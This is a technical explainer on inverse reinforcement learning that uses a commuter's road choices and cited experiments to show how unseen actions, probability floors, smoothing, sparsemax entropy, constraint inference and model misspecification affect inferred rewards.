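Clipping does little harm when the only goal is to imitate the agent in the same environment. With a floor of 0.001, an imitator that follows the clipped policy for the four roads takes C or D on about one morning in 500. If that is too often, perhaps because an unseen action could be dangerous, the imitator can take the most probable action every time.

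An experiment by Kalweit and colleagues is consistent with this. Their simulated agent moved around a grid of 1,024 squares with five actions available in each, giving 5,120 combinations of square and action. A record of 512 trajectories, each eight steps long, contains 4,096 actions, so at least a fifth of the combinations must have a count of zero. Even so, with more than 256 trajectories, their methods outperformed two maximum-entropy methods, one with a linear reward and one with a neural network. The experiment measured how much true reward a policy based on the inferred reward would lose in the same grid, so it did not test transfer. With smaller records, the neural network did better because it could apply what it learned in one square to others.

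Comparing plans in an unchanged environment is reliable only if the plans avoid unseen actions. Suppose the driver chooses a road every morning with γ = 0.9, and we use the clipped log-policy as the reward. Taking B every morning is worth −16.1. Taking C once and A every morning after that is worth −8.9 if the floor is 0.001, which makes it the better plan, but −20.4 if the floor is 10⁻⁸, which makes it the worse one.

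Rerunning the inference with a different floor can show which rewards the floor affects. The formula for r₁ and r₂ implies that lowering ε by a factor of 1,000 changes each reward by 6.91 × r₂, where 6.91 is the natural logarithm of 1,000. When the rewards average zero, A's reward rises from 3.69 to 7.14 as the floor drops from 0.001 to 0.000001, so its r₂ is 0.5. The difference between A and B does not change, so it comes entirely from the driver's choices. The difference between B and C grows by 6.91, so its size depends on the analyst's choice of floor.

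## Do other estimates of the unseen probabilities give better rewards?

A fixed floor gives an unseen action the same probability after ten visits as after a thousand. Smoothing avoids this by adding a pseudo-count α to the count of every action before computing frequencies:

smoothed π(a) = (times taken + α) ÷ (all visits + α × number of actions)

With a pseudo-count of 1, the driver's counts of 8, 2, 0 and 0 become 9, 3, 1 and 1. With a pseudo-count of α and λ = 1, the reward gap between A and an unseen road is log((8 + α)/α).

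| Counts | Pseudo-count | Gap between A and B | Gap between A and C or D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 2, 0, 0 | 1 | 1.10 | 2.20 |
| 8, 2, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1.22 | 2.83 |
| 8, 2, 0, 0 | 0.01 | 1.38 | 6.69 |
| 800, 200, 0, 0 | 1 | 1.38 | 6.69 |

The last two rows agree because only the ratio of the pseudo-count to the counts matters. The penalty on an unseen road therefore grows with the length of the record, by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase once the record is long. If the agent visits one state once and another 1,000 times, always taking the same action, a pseudo-count of 1 puts the other actions 0.69 below the one taken in the first state and 6.91 below it in the second. A floor of 0.001 puts them 6.9 below it in both states.

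Smoothing also causes smaller errors at earlier decisions than a floor does. In the example with two second junctions, where the driver took all four exits on the left but only two on the right, a floor of 0.001 made the right turn look worse by 2.17. A pseudo-count of 1 reduces this spurious difference to 0.13.

But smoothing, unlike clipping, pulls the probabilities of the observed actions towards each other. It can also outweigh the data when there are many actions and few observations. If an agent with 40 actions takes the same one on all ten visits, a pseudo-count of 1 gives that action a probability of only 22 per cent. C and D still receive equal rewards. And if the driver would never take C, the gap between its inferred reward and those of the actions the driver does take keeps growing with more observations, so someone who watches for 10 mornings infers different rewards from someone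 who watches for 1,000.

### The pseudo-count is a prior

In Bayesian terms, a pseudo-count expresses what the observer believed before seeing the record. With a value of 1, the observer considered every possible policy equally plausible. With a value of 0.01, the observer expected the driver to take the same road almost every time, without knowing which road.

This belief strongly affects the estimated gap between A and C. With a pseudo-count of 1, the ten mornings give a 95 per cent probability that the gap lies between 0.7 and 5.9. With a pseudo-count of 0.01, the same mornings give a 95 per cent range of 5.1 to about 370, which barely overlaps the first.

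An analyst with records of many drivers can justify a pseudo-count by showing that it predicts choices left out of the calculation. Records of one driver at one junction provide little data for that test.

### What economists learned from empty cells

Economists met this problem early because one of their main methods starts by counting people's choices. *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models* (Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller, 1993) introduced the method and applied it to parents' decisions about contraception. The analyst estimates choice probabilities from people in the same or similar states, then uses them to calculate the value of each choice. This avoids solving the whole decision problem again for every guess at the reward.

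In *A Simulation Estimator for Dynamic Models of Discrete Choice* (1994), Hotz, Miller and colleagues tested a version of the method on simulated data from Rust's model of bus engines, in which a fleet manager decides each month whether to replace a bus's engine. The state is the engine's mileage, divided into 90 categories, and the reward depends on only two unknown numbers, a replacement cost and a maintenance cost.

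When the true replacement cost is 8, the monthly chance of replacement rises from about 0.03 per cent to a peak of around 14 per cent, so some mileage categories contain no replacements. The method uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of replacing divided by the probability of keeping, which are undefined for these categories. Hotz and colleagues first dropped them, then tried other repairs. The table gives the average estimate of the replacement cost over 100 simulated samples. A bus-month is one bus observed for one month.

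| Method | True cost 8, 10,000 bus-months | True cost 8, 50,000 bus-months | True cost 2, 10,000 bus-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood with the full model | 8.04 | 8.03 | 2.02 |
| True probabilities in the log-odds | 7.97 | 7.99 | 1.96 |
| Drop categories without replacements | 6.51 | 7.58 | 1.99 |
| Cox's correction | 6.30 | 7.26 | 1.78 |
| Kernel smoothing | 7.50 | 7.88 | 1.93 |
| Keep only the first 20 categories | not tried | not tried | 2.00 |

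When the true cost was 8, dropping categories made the estimate 19 per cent too low in the smaller samples. Using the true probabilities in the log-odds almost eliminated the bias, so most of the bias came from poor estimates of those probabilities.

Dropping categories with no replacements can cause this, because the remaining categories make replacement look more common, and therefore cheaper, than it is. Suppose 10,000 bus-months are split evenly, with 111 in each category, and the true probability of replacement in one category is 0.0003. That category has about a 3 per cent chance of containing a replacement. If it contains none, the analyst discards it. If it contains at least one, the empirical frequency is at least 1/111, or 30 times the true probability.

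Cox's correction, a standard adjustment that works like a pseudo-count, did even worse. A pseudo-count of one half would give a category with 111 bus-months and no observed replacements a replacement probability of 0.0045, about 15 times the true value. Smoothing makes a rare action look too attractive when its true probability is far below one over the number of visits.

Kernel smoothing assumes that the probability changes gradually with mileage, so it replaces each category's frequency with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' frequencies. It was the best correction when the true cost was 8. The bandwidth sets how widely the method averages, and the table shows the most accurate of the five bandwidths tried for that case. An analyst with real data has to choose a bandwidth without knowing the true cost, and Hotz and colleagues suggest cross-validation.

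With a true cost of 2, replacements are common and few buses reach high mileages. Kernel smoothing gave a worse estimate than dropping did in this case. Ignoring everything beyond the twentieth category worked best, and it discarded only 58 of the 10,000 observations.

The analyst can drop categories here and still estimate their rewards, because the same two numbers determine the reward in all 90. If every action in every state has its own reward, the analyst can't estimate the reward for a dropped cell.

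### Replacing the counts with the model's own predictions

In 2002, Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira proposed a correction, which Rawat and Rust describe. The analyst first fits the reward using the counted frequencies and computes the softmax policy it implies. The analyst then replaces the frequencies with that policy and fits the reward again. The softmax policy gives every action a nonzero probability, so empty cells enter only the first round. If repeated rounds converge, they reach the same estimate as maximum likelihood with the full model.

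Even the first round works when some frequencies are zero, because this method uses the frequencies to calculate the value of following a policy. That calculation multiplies the logarithm of each action's probability by the probability itself, so an untaken action contributes nothing. For rewards of 0, −1, −2 and −5 at λ = 1, the driver's soft value is 0.41. Her empirical policy gives an average reward of −0.20 and an entropy bonus of 0.50, for a total of 0.30. The error of 0.11 equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies.

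The error is small because the soft value is the highest value any policy can achieve, and small changes near a maximum have little effect. According to Rawat and Rust, noise in the initial frequencies therefore doesn't affect the precision of the estimate in very large samples. It can still matter in smaller samples, which is a reason to repeat the rounds.

The correction works when a few parameters determine many rewards. It cannot help with the four roads if each has its own reward, because the rounds should approach the maximum-likelihood estimate, which does not exist in that case.

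### Borrowing from other states

Machine-learning researchers often estimate the policy with a classifier that takes a description of the state and returns a softmax over the actions. If two junctions have similar descriptions, a recorded trip on C from one raises the estimated probability of C at the other. This is reasonable if the driver treats the junctions alike, but misleading if roadworks have closed C at one of them and the description omits the closure.

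If C never appears in the record, the classifier has no examples of it to generalise from. An unpenalised classifier that can adjust C's probability separately will keep lowering it until training stops.

The choice of classifier can matter even when every action is fairly common. In a simulation with five actions and 1,000 trajectories, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* compares a policy estimated by behavioural cloning with one from adversarial IRL, which trains a policy against a second network trained to distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. GenPQR's mean squared error in the reward was 0.37 with the cloned policy and 0.63 with the adversarial one. The cloned policy also predicted new actions better. However, when less accurate boosted decision trees replaced the neural network in the second step, the error was 1.07 with either policy,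 so the better policy estimate no longer helped.

Penalised maximum likelihood adds an explicit preference to the fit, for example for policies that change gradually between states. Belomestny and colleagues estimate the policy this way, and some of their error bounds assume that each action's soft Q-value varies smoothly with the state. Under that assumption, data on C in one state can inform the estimate for C in similar states. If the agent never takes C in any state, the assumption provides no information about C, and the estimate depends on the penalty and on the minimum probability the analyst allows.

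### Putting the prior on the reward

The analyst can also penalise extreme rewards directly. Suppose that, before seeing the record, we believe each road's reward in units of λ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The most probable rewards then maximise

log-likelihood − ½ × (the sum of the squared rewards)

For the ten mornings, we calculate rewards of 1.39 for A, 0.13 for B and −0.76 for both C and D. The gap between A and C is 2.16, close to the result with a pseudo-count of 1. The gap rises to 5.75 if the standard deviation is 10 instead of 1, or if it stays at 1 and there are 1,000 mornings with the same proportions.

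A prior on rewards can include knowledge that a pseudo-count leaves out. If D is a much longer road than C, the analyst can give D's reward a lower prior mean, so the two unseen roads no longer get the same estimated reward. But in sequential decisions, the prior also selects among rewards that differ only by shaping, and no amount of data from one environment can correct that choice.

Bayesian IRL estimates a probability distribution over rewards instead of only the most probable reward. Ramachandran and Amir introduced it in 2007, using random sampling that becomes slow in large problems. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) uses variational inference, which approximates the distribution that Bayes' rule would give with one that is easier to compute. The method assumes that the expert is Boltzmann-rational, with choices that depend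 on ordinary optimal Q-values.

The method trains a neural network to output a normal distribution over these Q-values, including the correlations between them. It computes rewards from Q-values because that takes one step, while computing optimal Q-values from rewards requires planning. The training objective favours distributions that make the recorded actions more likely and penalises moving the distribution over rewards away from the prior. An earlier variational method by Alex Chan and Mihaela van der Schaar used a single estimate of the Q-values, which made the rewards look more certain than they were.

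The prior restrains the reward for an unseen action only if the penalty covers that action. In a small problem, the analyst can apply the penalty to every state and action. In continuous problems, Bajgar and colleagues apply it to the expert's recorded transitions and to any additional data. With expert data alone, the penalty does not directly cover actions the expert never took, so the rewards for those actions depend on how the network extrapolates. They recommend adding other trajectories, such as the learner's own attempts, because knowing the uncertainty is especially useful where the expert did not go.

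### Learning from every action

The step after estimating the policy can also make the reward inaccurate. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* tests this by giving the same estimated policy to GenPQR and to DeepPQR, which learns its normalisation from anchor actions alone.

The simulated agent follows the maximum-entropy model, with five actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and trajectories of ten steps. The anchor action's true reward is zero, and the experiment varies how often the agent takes that action. The errors are averages over 100 runs.

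| Trajectories | Anchor actions in the data | DeepPQR's mean squared error | GenPQR's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 311 (16%) | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 1,559 (16%) | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 6,280 (25%) | 0.70 | 0.60 |

GenPQR has the largest advantage when anchor actions are scarce, which also explains its lead in the simulation with up to 40 actions. These results do not test how it handles zeros, because even the "rare" anchor made up 16 per cent of the record and both methods used probabilities clipped at 0.01.

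Another experiment, with 20 actions and 2,500 trajectories of behaviour, replaces the anchor with measured outcomes. The average reward in each state comes from a second data set which, as in the hospital example, records states and rewards but not actions.

With 100 trajectories in the second data set, this method was no more accurate than GenPQR with an anchor. With 5,000 trajectories, its error fell to 0.210, compared with 0.443 for GenPQR with an anchor and 2.253 for DeepPQR. Knowing the true policy and average rewards would have reduced the error to 0.097, so more than half of the remaining error came from estimating them.

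Knowing the driver's average reward, g, would determine the rewards for A and B but not for C or D. With λ = 1 and her empirical policy, A's reward is g + 0.28 and B's is g − 1.11. The rewards for C and D are still −∞, because roads she never takes do not contribute to the average. To estimate C's reward, the analyst would need outcomes from C, perhaps from other drivers who share her preferences.

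### Reporting an interval

The analyst can report every reward compatible with the record instead of choosing one probability for C. After ten mornings, the 95 per cent upper limit on C's probability is 0.26. If A's probability stays at 0.8, the gap between A and C is at least log(0.8/0.26), or about 1.1. If A and B both shrink in proportion to make room for C, the minimum gap is the 0.83 found earlier, so the more cautious interval runs from 0.83 to infinity.

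This is enough for any decision that would be the same for every value in the interval. If one unit of reward is worth £1.44, as in the toll example, a council that wants to make C as attractive as A can rule out payments below about £1.20, but it cannot tell from the record whether £5 or £50 would be enough.

Comparisons between plans work the same way. With γ = 0.9, taking A every morning is better than taking C once and then always A, because C is worse than A at every value in the interval. Taking B every morning earns 13.9 less reward than always taking A. Taking C once and then always A is therefore better than always taking B if the gap between A and C is below 13.9, and worse if it is above. The record is not enough to tell which plan is better, although any single pseudo-count would give a definite answer.

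The interval is also too wide to predict what the driver would do if A and B both closed. A single trip on C would supply the missing maximum. If she took C on the eleventh morning, the estimated gap would be log 8, or 2.08, with a rough 95 per cent interval from 0 to 4.2.

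## Which models of behaviour allow an action to have zero probability?

Clipping, smoothing and priors replace zero probabilities with positive ones so that the maximum-entropy model still applies. The alternative is to use a model that allows zeros. An agent can leave an action unused if the entropy bonus per unit of probability stays finite as the action's probability approaches zero. With Shannon entropy, the measure used so far, this bonus grows without limit.

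### An entropy with a limited bonus

Lee, Choi and Oh (2018), in *Maximum Causal Tsallis Entropy Imitation Learning*, replace Shannon entropy with a member of the Tsallis family. In a single state it is

W(π) = ½(1 − Σ π(a)²)

which is half the chance that the agent would choose differently on two independent occasions. Suppose the agent maximises expected reward plus λW, and write z(a) for Q(a)/λ. In a single decision it maximises

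Σ π(a)z(a) + ½(1 − Σ π(a)²)

subject to a total probability of one. Setting the derivatives to zero makes z(a) − π(a) equal to the same number, τ, for every action the agent uses. An unused action must have a z of at most τ, since otherwise the agent would gain by giving it some probability. Both conditions fit in one formula, which machine-learning researchers call the sparsemax:

π(a) = max(0, z(a) − τ)

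To find τ, we rank the actions from best to worst. The i-th best has non-zero probability if 1 + i × z(i) is greater than the sum of the i largest values of z. If K actions pass this test, τ is the sum of their z-values minus one, divided by K. For roads with rewards of 0, −1, −2 and −5 and λ = 2, the z-values are 0, −0.5, −1 and −2.5. A and B pass and C fails, so τ = (−0.5 − 1)/2 = −0.75.

| Road | Reward | Probability at λ = 1 | Probability at λ = 2 | Probability at λ = 5 |
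|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| B | −1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| C | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| D | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lee and colleagues object that the softmax assigns too much probability to bad actions when there are many of them. Suppose one action has a value 3 higher than each of 39 others. At λ = 1, a softmax agent takes the best action only 34 per cent of the time, while a sparsemax agent always takes it.

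### What the ten mornings imply under sparsemax

Inverting the sparsemax requires only subtraction. The driver's empirical policy was 0.8 for road A, 0.2 for B, and 0 for C and D, so in units of λ, A is better than B by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Each zero gives only an inequality. We know that z for C and D is at most τ, which is 0.8 below A's value, so both roads are at least 0.8 worse than A. Moving a little probability from A to C would raise W by 0.8 per unit moved, so the driver gives C zero probability if it is worse than A by at least that much.

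If A and B differ only by a £2 toll, 0.6λ is £2, so λ is £3.33. A council would then have to pay at least £2.67 to make C as attractive as A.

The inequality also removes the need for infinite feature weights. Suppose the roads take 10, 20, 30 and 40 minutes and the driver cares only about time. Under sparsemax, a penalty of 0.06 per minute reproduces her record exactly, including the zeros. If she had taken A every morning, no finite penalty would make the maximum-entropy model match her record, but sparsemax would match it with any penalty of 0.1 per minute or more.

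For decisions in sequence, Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive a reward that fits any policy under a broad class of entropies. It requires only the entropy and its gradient. They did not settle whether other rewards, apart from those produced by shaping, fit as well. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answered this by finding the complete set. For the entropy W, it consists of

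r(s,a) = λ(π(a|s) − ½ − ½ Σ π(b|s)²) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a)v(s′) − u(s,a)

The middle terms are potential shaping. The new term, u, is zero for actions the agent takes and can be any non-negative number for those it never takes. Each zero in the policy therefore leaves one more reward value undetermined, with an upper limit but no lower limit.

All the quantities in this formula are finite. One example is the agent that moves from A with probability 0.8 and never moves from B. If γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and staying in either place has a reward of zero, then moving from A has a reward of 6.36 and moving from B has a reward of at most −6.76. The maximum-entropy model gave rewards of 15.87 and −∞ for these moves.

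A bad normalisation can still spread the uncertainty to other states. Suppose the rewards in each state must average zero. When u is zero, moving from A earns 0.46 more than staying. This difference shrinks by 0.45 for every unit added to u and becomes negative once u exceeds about 1. Whether the agent appears to prefer moving or staying in A therefore depends on u, which we cannot infer from its behaviour.

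### Experiments with sparsemax imitation

Lee and colleagues tested their method, which uses Tsallis entropy, on simulated movement. In the first experiment, an agent tries to reach one of four goals while avoiding four repellent points. They generated 300 demonstrations from an expert trained with a sparse model, then compared their method with two imitation methods based on Shannon entropy, using seven random seeds. All three methods collected similar rewards, but when their policies had the same number of components, only the Tsallis method learned to reach all four goals.

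The second experiment used four simulated robots and 4, 11, 18 or 25 demonstrations, with three seeds each. The Tsallis method earned the highest average reward on three robots as demonstrations were added, and roughly tied with a Shannon-entropy method on the fourth.

These results concern imitation, because the experiments did not measure whether the inferred reward was correct. They also test zero probabilities only indirectly, because the robots' actions are continuous and the policy is a weighted mixture of bell curves. Sparsemax can give a curve zero weight, but each remaining curve gives every possible action some probability density.

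### The choice of entropy

The Tsallis family of entropies, indexed by q, includes W at q = 2 and approaches Shannon entropy as q approaches 1. In Jeon and colleagues' formula, the reward gap between A and B is proportional to π(A)^(q−1) − π(B)^(q−1). For q above 1, setting π(B) to zero gives the smallest possible gap between A and an unused road. We can compare the entropies by fixing the gap between A and B at £2.

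| Index q | Smallest gap between A and C, as a multiple of the gap between A and B | In pounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Shannon) | infinite | no finite amount |
| 1.1 | 7.7 | £15.45 |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | £4.00 |
| 2 | 1.33 | £2.67 |
| 3 | 1.07 | £2.13 |

The record is the same in every row, but the lower limit on the payment for C depends on q, which the analyst chooses. With clipping, the payment itself similarly depended on the floor. An inequality is still the safer result because it allows larger values.

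Not every Tsallis entropy allows zero probabilities. According to Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, an entropy rules them out if its gradient grows without limit as a probability π approaches zero. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses Tsallis entropy with q = ½, whose gradient grows like 1/√π. Zeros are then even more troublesome than under Shannon entropy. With a probability floor of 0.001, the gap between A and C is 27 times the gap between A and B, rather than 4.8 times.

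*Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mai, Chan and Jaillet, 2019) generalises the entropy for a different purpose, to handle overlapping routes. Its conditions amount to letting the temperature vary from state to state, so every action keeps a positive probability.

Even when we know the full policy, what we infer from it depends on which entropy we assume. For the driver whose true probabilities are 0.76, 0.19, 0.049 and 0.001 for A, B, C and D, the maximum-entropy model predicted that she would take C on 98 per cent of mornings if A and B closed. Under sparsemax, the inferred reward for C is only 0.048 higher than for D, so the prediction is 52 per cent.

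An analyst could choose between the two models by observing how she responds to a higher toll. Suppose the toll on B rises by £1.33, and she continues to ignore C and D. Sparsemax predicts that she stops using B altogether, while the maximum-entropy model predicts that she still takes it on 9 per cent of mornings. Under the maximum-entropy model, the chance that she avoids B for fifty mornings is only about 1 per cent. Without such an experiment, researchers tend to choose an entropy that is easy to compute with. Jeon and colleagues note that a closed formula linking values to the optimal policy exists only for Shannon entropy and a few special values of q.

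### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

Without the entropy bonus, the agent is again the strictly optimal agent of Ng and Russell. Setting λ to zero removes the first term from the formula for the complete set. Each action the agent takes must then be exactly as good as the best alternative, and each action it never takes may be worse by any amount. Researchers call the rewards that meet these conditions the feasible reward set. The formula no longer contains a logarithm, so zero probabilities no longer produce infinities. But the set always contains the constant rewards, and it again doesn't depend on how often the driver took each road.

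Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, relax the requirement that the demonstrator be optimal. For each demonstrator, the analyst states an upper limit on how much less reward its behaviour earns on average than the best policy. Each limit gives a set of linear inequalities, and the analyst keeps the reward functions that satisfy all the inequalities.

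Under this relaxation, frequencies matter again, but differently from how they matter in the maximum-entropy model. Suppose the driver's choices cost her at most 40p a morning on average. She takes B on a fifth of mornings and A on the rest, so B can be at most £2 worse than A, and A at most 50p worse than B. Road C can be at most 40p better than the average of what she takes, but it can be worse by any amount. If a second driver with the same preferences always takes C and also loses at most 40p, C must be within 40p of the best road.

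Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of remaining rewards if the analyst keeps the earlier limits. Kim and colleagues prove that the set shrinks when a new demonstrator spends enough time on previously unseen actions and has a tight enough limit. They also give conditions under which the truly optimal policy is optimal or nearly optimal under the remaining rewards, even though no demonstrator is close to optimal. Together, the demonstrators must rule out every reward that would make the optimal policy look bad.

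To test this, they built a 20 by 20 grid with 20 shortcut portals, and each demonstrator knew about only some of them. The table shows how far the truly optimal policy falls short of the best policy under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 random maps (lower is better).

| Demonstrators | Number | Feasible set | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each new one knows one more portal than the last | 1 | 0.428 | 0.594 |
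| Each new one knows one more portal than the last | 20 | 0.002 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a different single portal | 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| Each knows a different single portal | 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

In the last two rows, most demonstrators walk past any given portal. The maximum-entropy method treats common behaviour as rewarding, so adding more of these demonstrators hardly helps.

One weakness of the measure is that a constant reward would score a perfect zero. Kim and colleagues avoid constant rewards by choosing a reward from the feasible set that separates the demonstrators as widely as possible from a poor baseline policy. In a second experiment, which is harder to pass with an uninformative reward, they trained a small language model to evaluate sequences of calls to five arithmetic tools, using five demonstrators who each knew one tool. The trained model ranked the correct sequence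 above a nearly correct one 70 per cent of the time on average, compared with 32 per cent for the maximum-entropy method and 50 per cent for a constant reward.

The limits on lost reward must come from outside the data. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these limits may be unavailable in practice, and suggest tuning them. They also suggest an optional penalty that requires unobserved actions to be worse than the best action by some margin. That margin would be another number the analyst chooses for actions without data, much like a clipping floor.

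### Treating an unseen action as forbidden

A driver may avoid C because a rule prohibits it. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume the analyst knows the reward and wants to find the rules. For example, a general model of a car might allow speeds of up to 500 km/h, while cars on a particular road never exceed 100. Their model applies the maximum-entropy assumption to the permitted actions and gives the forbidden ones probability zero.

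Forbidding an action removes its term from the sum in the softmax, so all remaining actions become more probable. The method looks for the prohibitions that make the record most likely without ruling out any action in it. Suppose we know that roads A, B, C and D have rewards of 0, −1, −2 and −5, with λ = 1. Forbidding C makes the ten recorded mornings 2.6 times as probable. Forbidding D makes them only 1.05 times as probable, because such a bad road would probably be missing from the record even if it were allowed.

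This comparison uses information that an inferred reward cannot contain. Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues explain in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that some unvisited states are forbidden, while others are permitted but offer little reward. Knowing the reward helps to distinguish them. If the reward is also unknown, a prohibition and a very low reward explain C's absence equally well. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this ambiguity as the reason for assuming that rewards are observable.

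Even with a known reward, forbidding anything the agent never did raises the likelihood of its observed behaviour at least slightly, so maximising likelihood alone would forbid all of it. Researchers therefore add a penalty for each constraint, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes, or stop adding constraints when the improvement becomes small. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* stops when the average log-likelihood per trajectory rises by less than a threshold. For the driver, forbidding C adds 0.094 and then forbidding D adds 0.005. With a threshold of 0.05, the method forbids C but permits D, the worse road. With a threshold of 0.5, it permits both.

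The threshold applies to an average, so it does not depend on the length of the record. If the driver never takes C, the gain from forbidding it is 0.094 whether the record covers ten mornings or 1,000. But even if C is permitted, there is a 39 per cent chance that the driver will not take it in ten mornings.

The same method infers separate preferences for groups of demonstrators along with their shared constraints. In simulations with 50 random sets of demonstrations, an average of 87 per cent of the states it marked as forbidden were forbidden, and it found 95.5 per cent of the true ones. Its mistakes include marking permitted states that no demonstrator happened to visit. Forbidding an unvisited state raises the likelihood of the demonstrations most when the state lies on an attractive route, so chance gaps in the record are most likely to cause errors there.

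Some rules limit how often an agent may take an action without banning it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two actions, with rewards 0 and 2, where the agent may take the better one at most three-quarters of the time. At λ = 1, the agent reaches that limit. An observer who ignores the rule infers that the rewards differ by log 3, or about 1.10, when the true difference is 2. An observer who knows the rule can infer only that the difference is at least log 3, because any such difference would produce the same behaviour.

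### Actions the agent does not consider

A driver may also never take C because it doesn't occur to her. In a model of limited consideration, the agent narrows the available actions to a subset, then chooses from it, for example by softmax. Scobee and Sastry use the same mathematical restriction to represent prohibitions. Telling the driver about C would lift the restriction if she simply hadn't thought of it, but not if C were prohibited.

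If she considers only A and B, the usual inversion still holds for those two roads, but her choices don't limit what the rewards of C and D could be.

The set of routes she considers may also vary from day to day. The probability of taking C is then the probability that she considers it multiplied by the probability that she chooses it when she considers it. If she takes C on 5 per cent of mornings, she may think of it on one morning in 20 and always take it, or think of it every morning and usually reject it. An observer who sees only her choices from a fixed list of roads cannot tell which explanation is right, but could if they also had a record of the routes she looked up on her phone.

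### Accidental and permanent zeros

These models differ in how much goes wrong when the analyst mistakes a sampling zero for a structural zero, or the reverse. For example, the driver from earlier, whose true probabilities are 0.76, 0.19, 0.049 and 0.001, might take neither C nor D in ten mornings.

If she follows the sparse model, inverting it assumes that she avoided the two missing roads deliberately and puts their rewards at least 0.8 below A's. The true gaps are 0.71 and 0.76, so both bounds are slightly too high. Under sparsemax, an error in the frequencies produces an error of the same size in the rewards, whereas the logarithm magnifies errors in small probabilities.

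The inequality should allow for the short record. After ten mornings, the 95 per cent limit on C's probability is 0.26. If the probabilities of A and B are reduced in proportion as before, the smallest gap between A and C falls from 0.8 to 0.33. After 100 mornings with the same proportions, the smallest gap is 0.75.

The first trip on C causes a bigger problem, because any reward that puts C below the threshold gives that trip a probability of zero and so a log-likelihood of −∞. Lee and colleagues avoid this by connecting their model to the Brier score, which measures the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and what happened. With the factor of one half that they use, the worst possible score for a single choice is 1. Under exact optimality, C could have been anything from as good as A to catastrophic before the trip, but afterwards it must be exactly as good as A. In constraint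 inference, the trip removes C from the list of possible prohibitions and leaves the assumed reward unchanged.

If C is a structural zero because the driver dislikes it, the sparse model is clearly better than smoothing. After 1,000 mornings in the same proportions, the sparse model still puts C at least 0.8 below A, while smoothing with a pseudo-count of 1 has widened the estimated gap from 2.20 to 6.69. But under both the sparse model and exact optimality, a permanent zero always implies that the action is no better than those in use. If roadworks had closed C or the driver had never heard of it, that inequality could be wrong by any amount, and a longer record would make the analyst more confident in it without correcting it.

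## How wrong is the reward when the agent does not follow the model at all?

Every method so far assumes that the agent turns rewards into choices in a particular way. If that assumption is false, the inferred reward can be badly wrong even when the record contains every action many times. We can't detect the error from the fit, because any policy that gives every action a positive probability fits the model under some reward, however the agent really chooses.

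### A procrastinator who seems to enjoy waiting

Suppose an employee has to file an expenses form each week, on Monday or Tuesday. Filing on either day means a loss of 4 in effort, and filing on Tuesday adds a penalty of 1, so Monday is better. But each day she gives later losses half the weight of immediate ones. On Monday morning she compares a loss of 4 for filing now with a loss of ½ × 5 = 2.5 for filing tomorrow. If she chooses between these by softmax with λ = 1, she waits in 82 per cent of weeks.

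An observer who knows the effort and the penalty assumes that she follows the maximum-entropy model without discounting. The log-odds of waiting are log(0.82/0.18) = 1.5. Under the model, they equal the reward for waiting minus the penalty of 1, so the observer infers that waiting gives her a reward of 2.5, when the true reward is zero. The inferred reward reproduces her behaviour exactly, and more weeks of data only make the wrong estimate more precise.

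The error matters once someone acts on this reward. An assistant that plans with it would file on Tuesday every week. If the firm dropped the deadline but kept a penalty of 1 for each day, the assistant would never file, because each day of delay appears to earn 2.5 and lose 1. The reward also mispredicts her choice on Sunday, when both days lie in the future and she weights them equally. She would then pick Monday 62 per cent of the time, but the inferred reward predicts 18 per cent.

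### Which mistakes are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which false assumptions still lead to a usable reward. They assume the observer has unlimited data and so knows the agent's policy. The agent's true reward produces this policy under a rule g, but the observer assumes a different rule, f, and finds a reward that would produce the same policy under f. They call f robust to g if every reward the observer could find is equivalent to the true one. They also require that the observer would find an equivalent reward if f were correct, and that g never produces a policy that would be impossible under f.

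They use two standards of equivalence. Two rewards meet the weaker standard if they have the same optimal policies. To meet the stricter one, they must also rank all other policies in the same order. For rewards that depend only on the state and action, Skalse and Abate's theorem implies that two rewards meet the stricter standard exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number.

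| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimality | None | None, and the ranking is uncertain even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the agent takes every action sometimes and its best actions most often | A wrong temperature |
| Maximum-entropy | A wrong temperature, and others with no simple description | A wrong temperature |

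The Boltzmann-rational model is the most tolerant because the observer gives the highest Q-value to the agent's most frequent action. If that action is the best one, the inferred reward has the right optimal policies, whatever the reason for the agent's other choices. The employee doesn't meet this condition because she takes the worse action most often. An observer who assumes exact optimality treats every action the agent takes as optimal and every other action as inferior, so an agent misleads this observer unless it takes all the optimal actions and no others.

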